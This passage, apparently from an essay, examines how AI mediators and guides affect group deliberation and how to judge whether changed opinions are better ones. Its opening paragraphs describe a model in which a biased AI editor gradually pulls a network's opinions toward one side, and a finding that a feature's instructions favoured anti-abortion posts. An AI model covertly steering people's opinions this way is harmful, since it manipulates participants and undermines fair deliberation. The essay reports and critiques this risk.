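Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, the AI pulls towards 1 with m = 0.9, and λ is 0.2. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.55, which few people would notice. But readers move towards the edited posts, the AI edits their next posts too, and opinions eventually settle at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times as large as the first. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

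This is a theoretical result about social networks, and a one-evening village meeting may end long before opinions settle. But it is a serious concern for conversational swarms, in which AI agents carry every point from one subgroup to another. A small design choice can also cause the bias. The researchers tested the instructions behind a feature on X that explains posts and found that it supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to a single guideline.

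*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) concludes that an AI guide didn't systematically steer participants who used it to reflect on an issue before discussing it with others. Their opinions moved by 0.73 points on average over the whole experiment, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the two comparison conditions. These similar averages can't establish the conclusion by themselves, because groups can move equally far in different directions. A stronger test would give some people an AI guide with a known bias and see whether they noticed or resisted it.

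### Whether a changed opinion is a better one

*Group deliberation* distinguishes problems whose solution one person can prove to the others from judgements that can't be proved. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51% in the virtual assembly. A supporter of open borders would probably say that people's judgement had improved, while an opponent would say the opposite. The figures show only that people changed their minds, so we can't use them to settle that disagreement.

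One answer is to judge the procedure, giving an opinion more respect if people formed it after hearing accurate information and the main arguments on each side, with an equal chance to speak and no pressure to conform. Organisers can check much of this without deciding what people ought to think. They can record who spoke, ask experts from both sides to review the briefing, and ask participants whether they felt pressured. People who used the Habermas Machine almost never reported unwanted pressure, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*.

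A good procedure makes some mistakes less likely, but the villagers who opposed the family could have followed one and still kept them out of the cottage, and the planters' assembly could have followed one and still voted for slavery. The organisers could invite people who disagree, but they would have to decide which disagreements to include. Debating whether to admit the family treats the villagers' prejudice as a respectable view, which it may not be. The choice of procedure therefore depends on values too, though people who disagree about the cottage may find it easier to agree on fair rules for discussing it.

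The other answer is to judge the results. Shugars (2020), in *Good Decisions or Bad Outcomes?*, simulated groups that exchanged reasons for and against connected policies. Groups with opposing factions did surprisingly well at finding the best policies, which suggests that disagreement can help if people are willing to learn from each other. But the best policies in a simulation are known only because its designer has already decided how good each one is, which is often what real villagers are arguing about.

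Results can still settle part of a dispute. If a villager opposes the ramp because she thinks it will cost £15,000, then changes her mind when she learns it will cost £3,000, her new opinion is better by her own standards. If she changes her mind after hearing a wheelchair user describe missing his granddaughter's school play, it is less clear whether her new opinion is better. She may have understood something important, or she may be giving one moving story more weight than the needs of people who weren't there to speak. Asking her again in six months would show whether the change had lasted, but not whether it was right.

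The American system for allocating donated kidneys shows the limits of judging a decision by its procedure or its results. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates debated the old rules, which relied on time spent waiting and the years of life a patient would gain. Critics thought these rules might be unfair to older people. After 20 years of repeated consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Its supporters can point to the people who finally had a say, or count how many more years patients live. But neither kind of evidence can prove that a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 65-year-old who has waited longer, and a patient who accepted every figure could still think the old rules were fairer.
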